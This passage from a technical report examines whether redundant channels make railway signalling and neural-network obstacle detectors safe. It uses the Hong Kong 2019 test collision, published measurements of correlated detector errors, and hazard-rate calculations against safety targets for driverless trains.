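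The experiment covers one small task, with one program per combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with twelve language models. Voting among five programs raised the average share of completely correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument that diversity has to change where the mistakes occur, not just how the programs look.

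A railway can run two programs and stop trains whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways did this around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Bishop compares this arrangement with a majority vote. Let *q* be the probability that a program has no faults, and assume pessimistically that all faulty programs make the same mistakes. A pair that must agree is then unsafe only if both programs are faulty, which has probability (1 − *q*)². A group of three that votes by majority is unsafe if at least two are faulty. With a *q* of 0.9, the probability of being unsafe is 1 percent for the pair and 2.8 percent for the group of three. The pair is safer but causes more stops, as 2oo2 does in any other fail-safe system.

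None of these experiments can confirm the failure rates that signalling requires, at which a single system would run for thousands of years between failures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to assume it.

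### The Hong Kong test collision

Making a channel different also requires new design work, which can introduce new faults. On 18 March 2019, two metro trains collided in Hong Kong because of an error in a backup computer that the designers had made partly different to avoid common-cause failures.

The operator, MTR, was rehearsing with a new signalling system on the Tsuen Wan line at night, with no passengers on board. The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the government department that investigated the accident, describes three computers for each control zone. Computer A controlled the trains. Computer B kept its data synchronised with A's so that it could take over at once. But if corrupted data made A fail, B would have the same data and might fail in the same way.

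Computer C was there for that case. The active computer sent it updates every 100 milliseconds, but left out six kinds of data so that errors in them could not spread. One kind covered conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers where two trains could collide if the system let them in together. When it took over, C was supposed to rebuild this information from trackside readings and its own stored data.

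The rehearsal that night involved 34 trains and simulated a failure of both A and B. C took over, but because of a programming error dating from July 2017, it never ran the routine that rebuilds the conflict zones. C's data showed no conflict zone at the crossover near Central station, so C allowed one train to enter the crossover while another was leaving the station across it. The first driver pressed the emergency stop button too late, and his train, moving at 19 km/h, hit the side of the other, which was moving at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

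The design documents explained that C would not receive certain data about routes and movement authorities, but they did not mention conflict zones, so the people who checked the software had no written requirement for testing how it handled them. The contractor had not fully simulated conflicting routes with both A and B out of action. An independent safety assessor had warned MTR since October 2018 about weaknesses in the contractor's software development, but nobody had identified this error or clearly advised MTR to stop the rehearsals.

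C differed from the other two computers only in its data. According to MTR's account, reproduced in *18 March 2019 TWL MTR crash report* (Tang, 2019), all three had the same hardware and common software. The difference in data protected against corrupted data, but it depended on an additional routine that the system needed only when C took over. Consultants hired by EMSD found no clear demonstration that C was necessary or beneficial. Felix Schmid, one of EMSD's experts, reported that MTR had asked for the design to meet strict availability targets.

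The error was dangerous because C, unlike a relay interlocking, treated missing information as permission. If the designers had made C withhold all movement authorities until it had confirmed a complete set of conflict zones, the same programming error would have kept both trains stopped.

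## Where the hardware assumptions fail for neural networks

Under EN 50129, a signalling engineer can argue that two processors checked by a comparator will stay safe when one of them breaks. The same argument doesn't work for two neural networks. Gleirscher and colleagues read the standard's annex on fault management as allowing redundancy to count only as protection against random hardware faults, not against mistakes left over from design, programming or training.

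This limit does little harm with ordinary software, because the standard relies on strict working methods to keep mistakes out. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that reasoning for the code that runs a network, and treat any mistakes that remain after development to SIL 4 as negligible. But flawless code can still run a network that misses obstacles, because those errors come from training. They conclude that the European railway standards alone are not enough to certify their obstacle detector, so they turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for such errors.

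The usual argument for redundant processors depends on six assumptions about failure, all of which are doubtful or false for neural networks. A second network may still be worth having, but its value depends on how the two networks err.

### Nobody can list the ways to fail

A simple electronic component can fail in only a few ways. A resistor, for instance, can break the circuit or drift from its value, and an engineer can work out what each failure does to a signal. EN 50129 provides no such list for processors, but engineers can compare two of them instead, since almost any wrong behaviour by one will show up as a difference.

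Engineers can also list much of what goes wrong in a sensor. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser light) into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The faults include dead pixels, weakening lasers and radar echoes that create ghost objects. They also published 94 software routines that add faults to recorded sensor data, so developers can see how their systems react.

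The network that interprets the data has no comparable list. As Delseny and colleagues point out, instructions determine what ordinary software does, while data determines what a learned model does. They describe three errors that are built into learning:

- The best network of the chosen type may still be unable to represent the right answer for every input.
- The training examples are only a sample of what the network will meet.
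- The training procedure may settle on worse values than the examples would allow.

These explain why a network will get some images wrong, but not which ones.

An engineer can add "network misses obstacle" to a fault tree, but can't divide it into a complete set of causes and rule them out one by one. Suppose a team finds that its network misses people who carry large umbrellas. The team can retrain it with more pictures of umbrellas, but a person with an umbrella at dusk, in rain, partly behind a mast, is a different input from the same person at noon. If a scene varies in only ten such respects, with five possibilities for each, there are nearly ten million combinations.

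### Errors return with the same scene

A trained network with fixed weights doesn't start failing at some point, as a transistor can. It gives the same result each time it processes a given image, whether right or wrong, so engineers can't assign a rate to its mistakes in the same way.

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, ran a trained network on the same image of a handwritten digit 10,000 times and got the same result every time. Rerunning the calculation therefore can't correct a network's mistake, although it is a common remedy for temporary hardware faults. If a stray particle flips a bit in a processor, a second run will probably give the right answer.

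The randomness in a neural network's failures comes from the scenes the train meets. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore multiply the probability that the detector misses an obstacle when one is present by how often obstacles or degraded images occur, which they put at twice in 24 hours. At that rate, a single network that missed 4 percent of obstacles would miss one about every 300 hours.

The result is an hourly rate, as EN 50129 requires, but it depends on the line as much as on the detector. On a line with 20 obstacles a day, the same network would miss ten times as many. If the obstacles there were mostly deer and the test images mostly showed cars, the 4 percent could be wrong too. A relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, such as temperature and vibration, but engineers can measure those and allow for them.

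A moving train at least keeps getting new images. If the network had a 4 percent chance of missing a person in each image, and the misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be about 1 in 10 million. But consecutive images are nearly the same, so a network that misses a person in one will probably miss the same person in the next. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), a study of automated driving, assumes that images taken less than a metre apart are strongly related and that little of the relationship remains after 10 metres. The paper presents this as a rough assumption, and it is even less certain for trains, which have to detect obstacles from much further away. A person 500 metres ahead looks only 2 percent larger after the train travels another 10 metres.

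Altering an image can help reveal a network's mistakes. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misread and rotated each one through a full circle. The network recognised every one at some angles. Rotating a correctly recognised 8 by up to 10 degrees usually made no difference. A system could therefore process both the original image and an altered version, and treat a disagreement as a warning. It would still miss some errors, because the network can make the same mistake on both versions.

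### Healthy copies don't always agree exactly

Unlike two interlocking computers, two healthy copies of a network may give slightly different outputs for the same data.

The reason is that computers usually round the numbers in a network to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But if the computer adds the two 0.4s first, the sum is 0.8, and adding 100 gives a result that rounds to 101. Large networks usually run on chips that split each sum among many units working in parallel. The order in which these chips combine the partial sums can vary with the type of chip and the software library, and sometimes from one run to the next.

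These differences are tiny, but they matter near a threshold. If a detector reports an obstacle at scores of 0.5 and above, one copy may calculate 0.50001 and report an obstacle while the other calculates 0.49999 and doesn't. A comparator that requires identical bits would stop the train over much smaller differences, even when the track is clear. Comparing the scores with a tolerance, as with speed sensors, avoids most of these stops.

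Engineers can also remove the problem by fixing the order of the operations, which usually slows the computation, or by using whole numbers, whose sum doesn't depend on the order as long as it fits in the memory set aside for it. Doran and Reif's networks used only one or two bits for each weight (a value that training adjusts), and their results were exactly repeatable. Delseny and colleagues list the effects of rounding as a concern but leave them out of their study.

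Exact agreement has limited value, however. Doran and Reif didn't test a pair of identical networks because they expected the comparison to reveal only random hardware errors, such as flipped bits. Those errors are worth catching, since a flipped bit could hide an obstacle. But identical copies share every mistake from training, just as two computers running the same program share its bugs.

### A missed obstacle looks like clear track

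Most failures in a track circuit reduce the current, so the designer knows in advance which way the relay will move. A neural network's errors have no such predictable direction. The same detector may miss a person and later mistake a shadow for one.

For a detector that outputs a list of objects, the dangerous error is also invisible. The list is empty both when the track is empty and when the network misses a person on the track. A lost connection or a crashed computer is easy to distinguish from these cases because regular messages stop arriving.

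Some networks classify the whole image instead, but they have a similar problem. According to Doran and Reif, most of these networks have no output for "don't know". A common last step converts the network's raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. With raw scores of 4 for "clear" and 0 for "obstacle", it gives 98 percent for "clear". This figure expresses only the gap between the two scores, although it looks like a probability. Training adjusts the scores on familiar images, and nothing forces them closer together when the input is out-of-distribution, such as an image of a sofa on a level crossing.

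Gleirscher and colleagues give a mathematical description of a classifier in which only a score of exactly 1 means "obstacle present" and every lower score means "no obstacle". If an obstacle fits none of the patterns the network has learned, the network therefore gives the permissive output, "no obstacle". An interlocking, by contrast, withholds permission unless it can prove that the track is clear. Training a network to recognise free track instead of obstacles comes closer to that principle, but the network can then mistake blocked track for free track.

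Lowering the threshold makes a detector more cautious. It will miss fewer obstacles and raise more false alarms, but an obstacle that barely affects the score will remain undetected at any usable setting. Doran and Reif tried a related measure, in which the system gave no answer if the two best scores were too close together. It removed only a few wrong answers and discarded more of the right ones. (The section on simpler components covers methods made specifically to detect unfamiliar inputs.)

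### Separate wiring doesn't separate the mistakes

Gleirscher and colleagues treat hardware failures in their two channels as independent because the channels have separate hardware. They recognise that separate hardware isn't enough to make the perceptors independent, because the perceptors could still evaluate images in a similar way, and they propose a statistical test to check for this.

Networks can share mistakes because of the scene, the training data or the labels. A person in grey clothes on grey ballast at dusk is difficult for any network that relies on camera images to detect. Networks trained on the same public images also share the gaps in those images. Labelling instructions are a less obvious source of shared mistakes. If annotators are told to skip anyone more than 80 percent hidden, every network trained on their labels will tend to treat such people as background. Collecting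 new images doesn't help if the instructions stay the same.

Doran and Reif observed the effect on a very easy task, reading handwritten digits. They tested two networks of different designs on 10,000 images. One misread 160 and the other 42, and on 19 images they gave the same wrong digit. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one image. Comparing their outputs would have caught the other errors, but only by rejecting the 158 images on which the networks disagreed.

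Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between such errors directly. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, or to sort small photographs into ten categories of animals and machines. The networks in a pair could differ in training data, structure and the method of setting initial weights.

| What differed between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
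| --- | --- | --- |
| none of the three | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| structure and initial weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| all three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Using networks with different structures had almost no effect on the correlation between their errors. Training them on separate data lowered it, but even the most diverse pairs had a correlation of around 0.60. On the letter images, each network in those pairs was wrong about 10.4 percent of the time. By the formula for correlated failures, both were wrong on about 6.5 percent of the images, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors had been independent.

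The researchers also sorted the images into eight equal groups by how confident the two networks were. For the most diverse pairs, the correlation on letters was 0.98 or higher in the four most confident groups but 0.27 in the least confident one. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too. An engineer therefore can't rely on high confidence to tell when agreement is trustworthy.

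Next they tried to make the networks' errors less correlated by penalising each network for favouring the other's wrong answers. The strongest penalty reduced the correlation on letters to just under 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 percent. A mild penalty worked better, leaving the correlation at around 0.5 but raising the accuracy of the combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5 percent.

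Different inputs reduced the correlation more than different training did. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Each network alone was right on 70 to 82 percent of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97 percent. Even so, the researchers estimate that with such correlations, the test data needed for a safety case would shrink by a factor of ten at most, which still leaves an unmanageable amount. They describe their experiments as preliminary and caution that the findings don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidars and radars.

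### Measurements on real cameras and lidars

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide much more relevant data in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only network and a lidar-only network on recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of real urban driving, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. They counted an object as found if the network's box and the labelled box, seen from above, overlapped by more than 30 percent of the total area they covered together.

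Both networks missed 31.2 percent of the objects. Cao and colleagues don't report a correlation, but it can be calculated from their figures, and so can the share of objects that both networks would have missed if their errors had been independent.

| Distance from the car | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
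| up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| all distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The two sensors' errors are correlated overall partly because distant objects are hard for both, just as some inputs were hard for every programmer in the software experiments. But the errors are also correlated within each distance band. Adding the camera to the lidar cuts the share of missed objects from 15.6 to 5.2 percent within 10 metres. It helps least beyond 50 metres, where the share falls only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. The second sensor is needed most at that range, because a train at speed needs far more than 50 metres to stop.

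The miss rates don't mean that a car would fail to detect a third of the obstacles in its way, because they include distant and partly hidden objects, badly placed detections count as misses, and each moment is scored separately. The rates also depend on the two networks chosen, and better networks missed less. Both networks were probably trained on the same labelled scenes, so the figures can't show how much of the correlation comes from the sensors and how much from the training.

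The camera alone found 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks, because small objects return few laser points. A designer could use these differences to decide which sensor to trust for each type of object, but they don't help with the 37.1 percent of pedestrians that neither network found.

No vote can recover those pedestrians. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) set upper and lower limits on what voting can achieve with any group of detectors. A voting rule gets right at most everything that at least one detector got right, and at least everything that all of them got right. Suppose a picture contains a person whom two detectors both find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. A vote will get one or two of the three objects right. Nagao and Machida developed their measures on images from a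 driving simulator and also count false alarms. If we apply the same reasoning to Cao and colleagues' data but count only missed objects, any rule for combining the two networks' reports would find between 37.8 and 68.8 percent of the objects.

For radar, there seems to be no published measurement of this kind from 2025 or 2026. Cao and colleagues leave radar to future work. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a related question with five networks that each combine camera and radar data. Blurring or distorting only the camera images made the combined results much worse, while disturbing only the radar had smaller effects. The networks depended mainly on the camera, so having two sensors didn't give them two channels in this report's sense. To use radar as a check, an engineer has to keep its result separate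 until the vote.

Measuring a correlation on test data is also much easier than proving that it is low enough. Suppose a railway wants two networks to miss the same obstacle no more than about once in 100 million obstacles. If their errors were independent, each network could miss one in 10,000, and by Gottschalk and colleagues' method about 37,000 test images without a miss would support that figure for each. But the correlation between their errors would have to be no more than about 0.0001, and showing this would take some 270 million images, even if the true correlation were zero. Testing the pair directly would take about 300 million, so arguing from independence would barely reduce the testing needed.

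### Periodic tests find only some hidden faults

The regular tests that find dormant faults in a signalling computer also work for a network's hardware. The computer can process stored images with known answers and compare the results with those from the day it entered service. A difference would reveal a damaged memory cell or a corrupted weight. But if the network has never been able to recognise a person lying between the rails, it will pass the test, however often it runs, unless one of the images shows that situation. In the double-failure formula, the detection time for such an error is therefore the whole life of the system.

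Operators could test the system physically by placing a dummy beside the line and checking that each passing train reports it. This would test everything from the lens to the output, including the effect of dirt on the lens. But it would test only one kind of obstacle in one place, much as the shunt test near Fort Totten checked only one end of the track circuit.

A network's performance can also decline without any change to the network, for example when new kinds of vehicle appear on level crossings or growing vegetation changes the background. Rerunning the network on stored images and comparing the results with the original ones can't reveal this. Staff would have to test the network regularly on new images that they have collected and labelled.

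During operation, there are no correct answers to check a system's output against, so some methods look for indirect signs of trouble. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes "perception reliability tests", which judge the health of a perception system without comparing its output to a fault-free version. Such tests often apply a threshold to some measure of data quality. For example, a robot that navigates by camera can lose track of its position when there is too little to see. These tests can detect bad conditions, but they may find no sign of trouble in a sharp, well-lit image where the system has missed a person.

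### How different are ordinary sensors and software?

A signalling engineer could reply that these problems are not new. Track circuits miss trains on rusty rails even when no component has failed. Nobody had listed the fault at Fort Totten in advance. On the A320, the two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one. The programming error in Hong Kong would have recurred whenever the same conditions did.

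The sensors that feed a network have such weaknesses too. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) gives two examples. A car's radar may send wrong data near a power transformer in the street, and a camera may be briefly blinded as the car comes out from under a bridge. Possenti and colleagues count the environment as a category of fault, although under a strict definition a sensor that can't see through fog isn't faulty.

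Replacing the network with hand-written rules would still leave unlisted failures, repeatable errors and silent misses. Gleirscher and colleagues want one of their two channels to use conventional image processing, which relies on such rules. They conclude from published reports that neither kind of channel can yet be expected to misclassify fewer than 2 percent of images. Much of the difficulty comes from having to recognise anything that might be on the track, in any weather.

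The reply is therefore right about several of the six assumptions. Inexact agreement is a practical problem with known remedies. Dependence on the environment and shared causes of failure are differences of degree, but they are large enough to matter. A signalling engineer may assume that careful methods have left almost no dangerous errors in an interlocking program, but nobody can assume that about a detector with an error rate of a few percent.

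Two differences go deeper. The first concerns the specification. The Hong Kong designers could have written down that the backup computer must rebuild its conflict zones, and a reviewer could then have found that the program never did so. "Detect every person on the track" is also a clear requirement, but nobody can translate it into a complete rule about pixels, and the weights of a network aren't instructions that a reviewer can check line by line. Correcting one error by further training may also change the network's answers to images that it used to get right. (This causes trouble with the railway software standard, which a later section covers.)

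The second assumption is that physics limits how wrong many ordinary sensors can be. A train can't slow down faster than its brakes allow, so a computer can recognise a sliding wheel and widen the interval for the train's position until the next balise. A designer can leave a margin for a position error of 50 or 100 metres. But if a detector misses a person, the braking computer has no distance to add a margin to.

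## Voting between obstacle detectors on a driverless train

If a train's only obstacle detector misses a person, the braking computer can't respond, but a second detector may find that person. The freight train that Gleirscher and colleagues describe therefore has six camera-based detection channels. They limit the design to trains travelling at up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

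### Six channels in three modules

The six channels form three pairs, called modules. One channel in each module is a neural network, and the other is a conventional image-processing program.

In the paper's model, a channel outputs 0 for no obstacle, 1 for an obstacle and 2 for an image too poor to use, such as one taken in dense fog. The module's voter passes on the higher of the two channels' numbers, so one report of an obstacle overrides a report of clear track, and a warning about the image overrides both. If the channels place an obstacle at different distances, the voter uses the shorter distance. The voter reports a perceptor fault to the train's control system if a disagreement lasts, since a brief one may just mean that one channel detected the obstacle a moment earlier.

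A second voter compares the three modules under a 3oo3 rule and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. An obstacle report from any of the six channels is therefore enough to stop the train. The system misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it, but it also brakes more often when there is no obstacle.

### Searching for kinds of obstacle that a network misses

The benefit of six channels depends on how often each channel misses an obstacle and how often different channels miss the same obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for each of these rates, but they don't report trying either test on a trained detector.

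The test for misses begins by sorting the images that the network labels as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network's label stays the same. A red car on a level crossing might turn into a blue one in this way. If every gradual change from a car to a fallen tree passes through images that the network labels as clear track, cars and trees are in different classes. The method uses geometry to find the classes, and replaces any steps in the network that have sharp corners with smooth approximations. For the conventional program, a class is all the images that follow the same path through the code.

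The testers then draw random pictures of obstacles from a large database until they have at least one from every class. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who buy packets until they have a full set of the coupons inside. If a network has three classes, which account for 60, 30 and 10 percent of obstacles, this takes about 11 pictures on average. If many pictures fit no class, the network has missed those obstacles, and the team must retrain it and start again.

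Even a complete set doesn't rule out another kind of obstacle that the network never recognises. The testers therefore assume that one exists, give it a probability of appearing and calculate how many more pictures they need to be fairly sure of drawing it. If it makes up one obstacle in 1,000, about 3,000 pictures give a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. If the network recognises the obstacle in every picture, the testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that unrecognised kinds make up less than one obstacle in 1,000.

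Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this to counting misses in a random sample, which needs enormous samples when misses are very rare. They cite an estimate that confirming a miss probability of 10⁻¹² would take about 10¹³ images. But their test has the same problem, because it can only reveal that the network misses a rare kind of obstacle if the sample includes one. Counting misses in the same 3,000 pictures would give the same limit of one in 1,000. The classes do add a useful check that the pictures have exercised every way the network recognises obstacles. Neither method can find a kind of obstacle that is absent from the database.

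### Testing whether the channels err independently

To test whether the two channels are independent, Gleirscher and colleagues give both the same pictures in the same order. They use a separate algorithm to identify the pixels that were essential to each result, then compare the two sets with a chi-square test, a standard statistical check for a relationship. If the test shows a relationship, they retrain the network on different data or change its structure. Otherwise, they conclude that the two channels miss obstacles independently.

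A neural network and a conventional program can both miss the same obstacle even when they rely on different pixels. To find a person in grey clothes at dusk, the network might rely on the outline of the head and shoulders, and the program on the contrast between the legs and the rails, but the poor light weakens both signals.

The test could also reject a good pair of channels. If both channels find most obstacles, their essential pixels will usually lie on the obstacle, wherever it is in the picture, so the two sets will be related because both channels are right. Most of the evidence will also come from obstacles that both channels found, although the safety calculation depends on those that both missed.

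A more direct test would count the obstacles that both channels miss. If each channel misses 400 of 10,000 obstacles and the channels are independent, both should miss about 16 of the same ones. A correlation of 0.6 would raise that number to about 246, which would be obvious. A correlation of 0.01 would raise it only to about 20, and since chance alone typically moves a count of 16 up or down by about four, a test of this size couldn't reliably reveal the correlation.

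### The calculation

As an example, Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the calculation has three steps:

- Both channels in a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
- All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- The system faces an obstacle or a degraded image twice in 24 hours, so the hazard rate is 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

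The THR is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design meets it with a factor of about 290 to spare.

Multiplying the two channels' miss rates leaves out faults in the sensors, the wiring and the voters. To check whether these matter, Gleirscher and colleagues built a probabilistic model of one module. They left the miss rates as unknowns and used a model checker, a program that works through a model's possible states, to calculate how likely the module was to miss an obstacle. Sensor and voter faults had no significant effect, so the module's failure probability was in practice the product of its two miss rates.

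One figure in the paper doesn't match its inputs. A single module that misses 0.0016 of obstacles and faces two demands in 24 hours has a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, but the paper prints about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The printed figure would roughly fit if half the demands were degraded images that the module always recognised, though the paper doesn't say this. Both figures are hundreds of times higher than the THR. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result for three modules, which is calculated from the 0.0016 miss rate.

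With two modules, the hazard rate would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just over the THR, so the design needs a third. With three, each channel could miss up to 10 percent of obstacles and the rate would still be only 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Six detectors of that quality would meet the THR, but only if their errors were independent.

Gleirscher and colleagues also use a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the system doesn't have to detect triple faults, because each module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. But the rule is one of the provisions on redundancy that they themselves read as covering only random hardware faults, and nearly all the failures in this calculation are classification errors.

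### The same calculation with correlated errors

The numbers in this part are illustrative, not estimates for a real train, because nobody seems to have measured how these six channels would err together.

Suppose the two channels in each module have a correlation of 0.6, close to the value Gottschalk and colleagues measured for their most diverse pairs of small networks. A network and a conventional program might have a lower correlation. By the formula for correlated failures, a module then misses 0.0016 + 0.6 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0246 of obstacles, 15 times as many as before. If the three modules are still independent, the hazard rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 12 times the THR. The system would meet the THR only if the correlation within each module were about 0.23 or lower.

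This assumption is still generous. A scene that is hard for both channels in one module is probably also hard for the other four, because all six use cameras pointed at the same track in the same light. Suppose instead that about 6.5 percent of obstacles are hard, and that each channel independently misses 62 percent of these and none of the others. Each channel then misses 4 percent of all obstacles, and the misses of any two channels have a correlation of 0.6, but the hazard rate rises to 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

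The beta factor gives another way to express shared misses. If β is the share of each channel's misses that is common to all six, the rate of common misses is:

**2/24 × 0.04 × β per hour**

To keep this below 10⁻⁷, β must be less than about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 33,000.

| Assumption about the misses | Obstacles that all six channels miss | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the THR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
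| all six channels independent | 1 in 244 million | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| correlation 0.6 within modules, modules independent | 1 in 67,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 times higher |
| 1% of each channel's misses common to all | 1 in 2,500 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 330 times higher |
| correlation 0.6 between any two channels, from shared hard scenes | 1 in 280 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 times higher |

Testing the modules in pairs also wouldn't show whether all three fail independently. Suppose any two modules miss the same obstacle as often as independence predicts, but whenever two miss it, the third does too. Every pair would pass a test of independence, yet the hazard rate would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 600 times the calculated figure.

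The alternative is to test all six channels together. Under the THR, they may all miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 obstacles. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 2.5 million independent pictures of obstacles, and at least one channel would have to detect the obstacle in every picture. If each train encountered two obstacles a day, a fleet of 1,000 trains would need more than three years to encounter that many.

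Car makers have a similar problem with road testing. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for reducing the amount of road testing. They found that every method had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding lidar or radar channels to lower the hazard rate further, which should also reduce the shared misses. A lidar supplies its own light, so dusk doesn't affect it the way it affects a camera. But when Cao and colleagues compared camera and lidar networks on city streets, the two still had a correlation of 0.40.

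### How good does detection have to be?

Whether these hazard rates are acceptable depends on the target, and published targets differ by a factor of thousands. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes analyses that partly contradict one another. One assigned safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 3 to several automated driving functions, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The German project safe.trAIn builds on that work. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes the project as an attempt to create a sound safety case for a driverless regional train in an open environment. The project considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate, which means the system may miss one obstacle in 100.

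To compare a rate per hour with a probability per obstacle, one has to know how often obstacles appear. With the two demands in 24 hours that Gleirscher and colleagues assume, the targets compare as follows:

| Target | Obstacles the system may miss | Rate per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| THR for the freight train | 1 in 830,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| upper limit of SIL 1 | 1 in 8,300 | 10⁻⁵ |
| safe.trAIn | 1 in 100 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

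The safe.trAIn target is more than 8,000 times looser than the THR. A single module with independent channels would meet it, because it misses 0.16 percent of obstacles. With a correlation of 0.6, the module misses 2.5 percent and does not meet the target, but three modules would meet it in every row of the earlier table, even with the shared hard scenes. The choice of target therefore determines how many channels the train needs and how much their independence matters.

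On a line with more obstacles, an hourly target also becomes harder to meet, while a target per obstacle stays the same.

A third possibility is to require a driverless train to be at least as safe as one with a driver. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, write in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that under a 2013 EU regulation, a railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, estimating the risk explicitly, or comparing the system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe. They argue that a human driver can serve as the similar system. Existing driverless trains are less suitable because metros run on protected track, and the mining company Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains cross desert and operate without obstacle detection.

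This approach requires a figure for how well drivers perform. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours, which at two obstacles a day would mean missing about one obstacle in 83. They contrast this with the estimate by Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, that drivers avoid only 28 percent of collisions in good visibility and 12 percent across all conditions.

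Railways record collisions but seldom near misses, so nobody knows how many obstacles drivers stop for. Lahneche and colleagues estimated this number by assuming that a driver can never stop in time at night or on a curve, so every obstacle in those conditions causes a recorded accident. If obstacles are equally common in all conditions, the accident rate at night or on curves shows how often they appear everywhere. Any lower accident rate by day on straight track must then be due to drivers who stopped in time.

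A large European railway operator supplied 921 accident records from one region, of which 611 were usable. Daylight running on straight track, where visibility is good, made up 41.55 percent of train traffic but only 33.72 percent of accidents. Other conditions made up the remaining 58.45 percent of traffic and 66.28 percent of accidents. The accident rate in good visibility was therefore about 72 percent of the rate in other conditions, meaning that about 28 percent of collisions were avoided (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent).

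That interval covers only chance variation in the accident sample, and the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If obstacles were 20 percent more common by day on straight track than elsewhere, the same data would mean that drivers avoid about 40 percent of collisions there, or about 11 percent if obstacles were 20 percent less common. The records include wild animals and people who meant to be hit, and there is no obvious reason why either should be spread evenly over day and night.

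The assumption about curves is doubtful too. Lahneche and colleagues counted track as curved if its radius was less than 10 kilometres, but a curve close to that limit deviates only about 3 metres from a straight line over 240 metres. Drivers can probably see far enough there to avoid some collisions, in which case the method underestimates drivers' performance. Four of the six authors work for Futurail, a company that develops driverless trains and would benefit from a low benchmark.

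In German field trials that Tagiew and Balaji summarise, drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. A freight train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 790 metres to stop from 120 km/h, even if the driver reacts instantly. If the driver first sees the person at 240 metres, the train will still be moving at about 100 km/h when it reaches them.

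A driver can therefore detect nearly every obstacle and still hit most of them, so comparing the 28 percent with a detector's miss rate is misleading. A detector that detected every obstacle within 240 metres would prevent no more collisions at that speed than an alert driver who sees equally far. A fair comparison would count the collisions that each avoids on the same train and line, and so would have to account for the detector's range.

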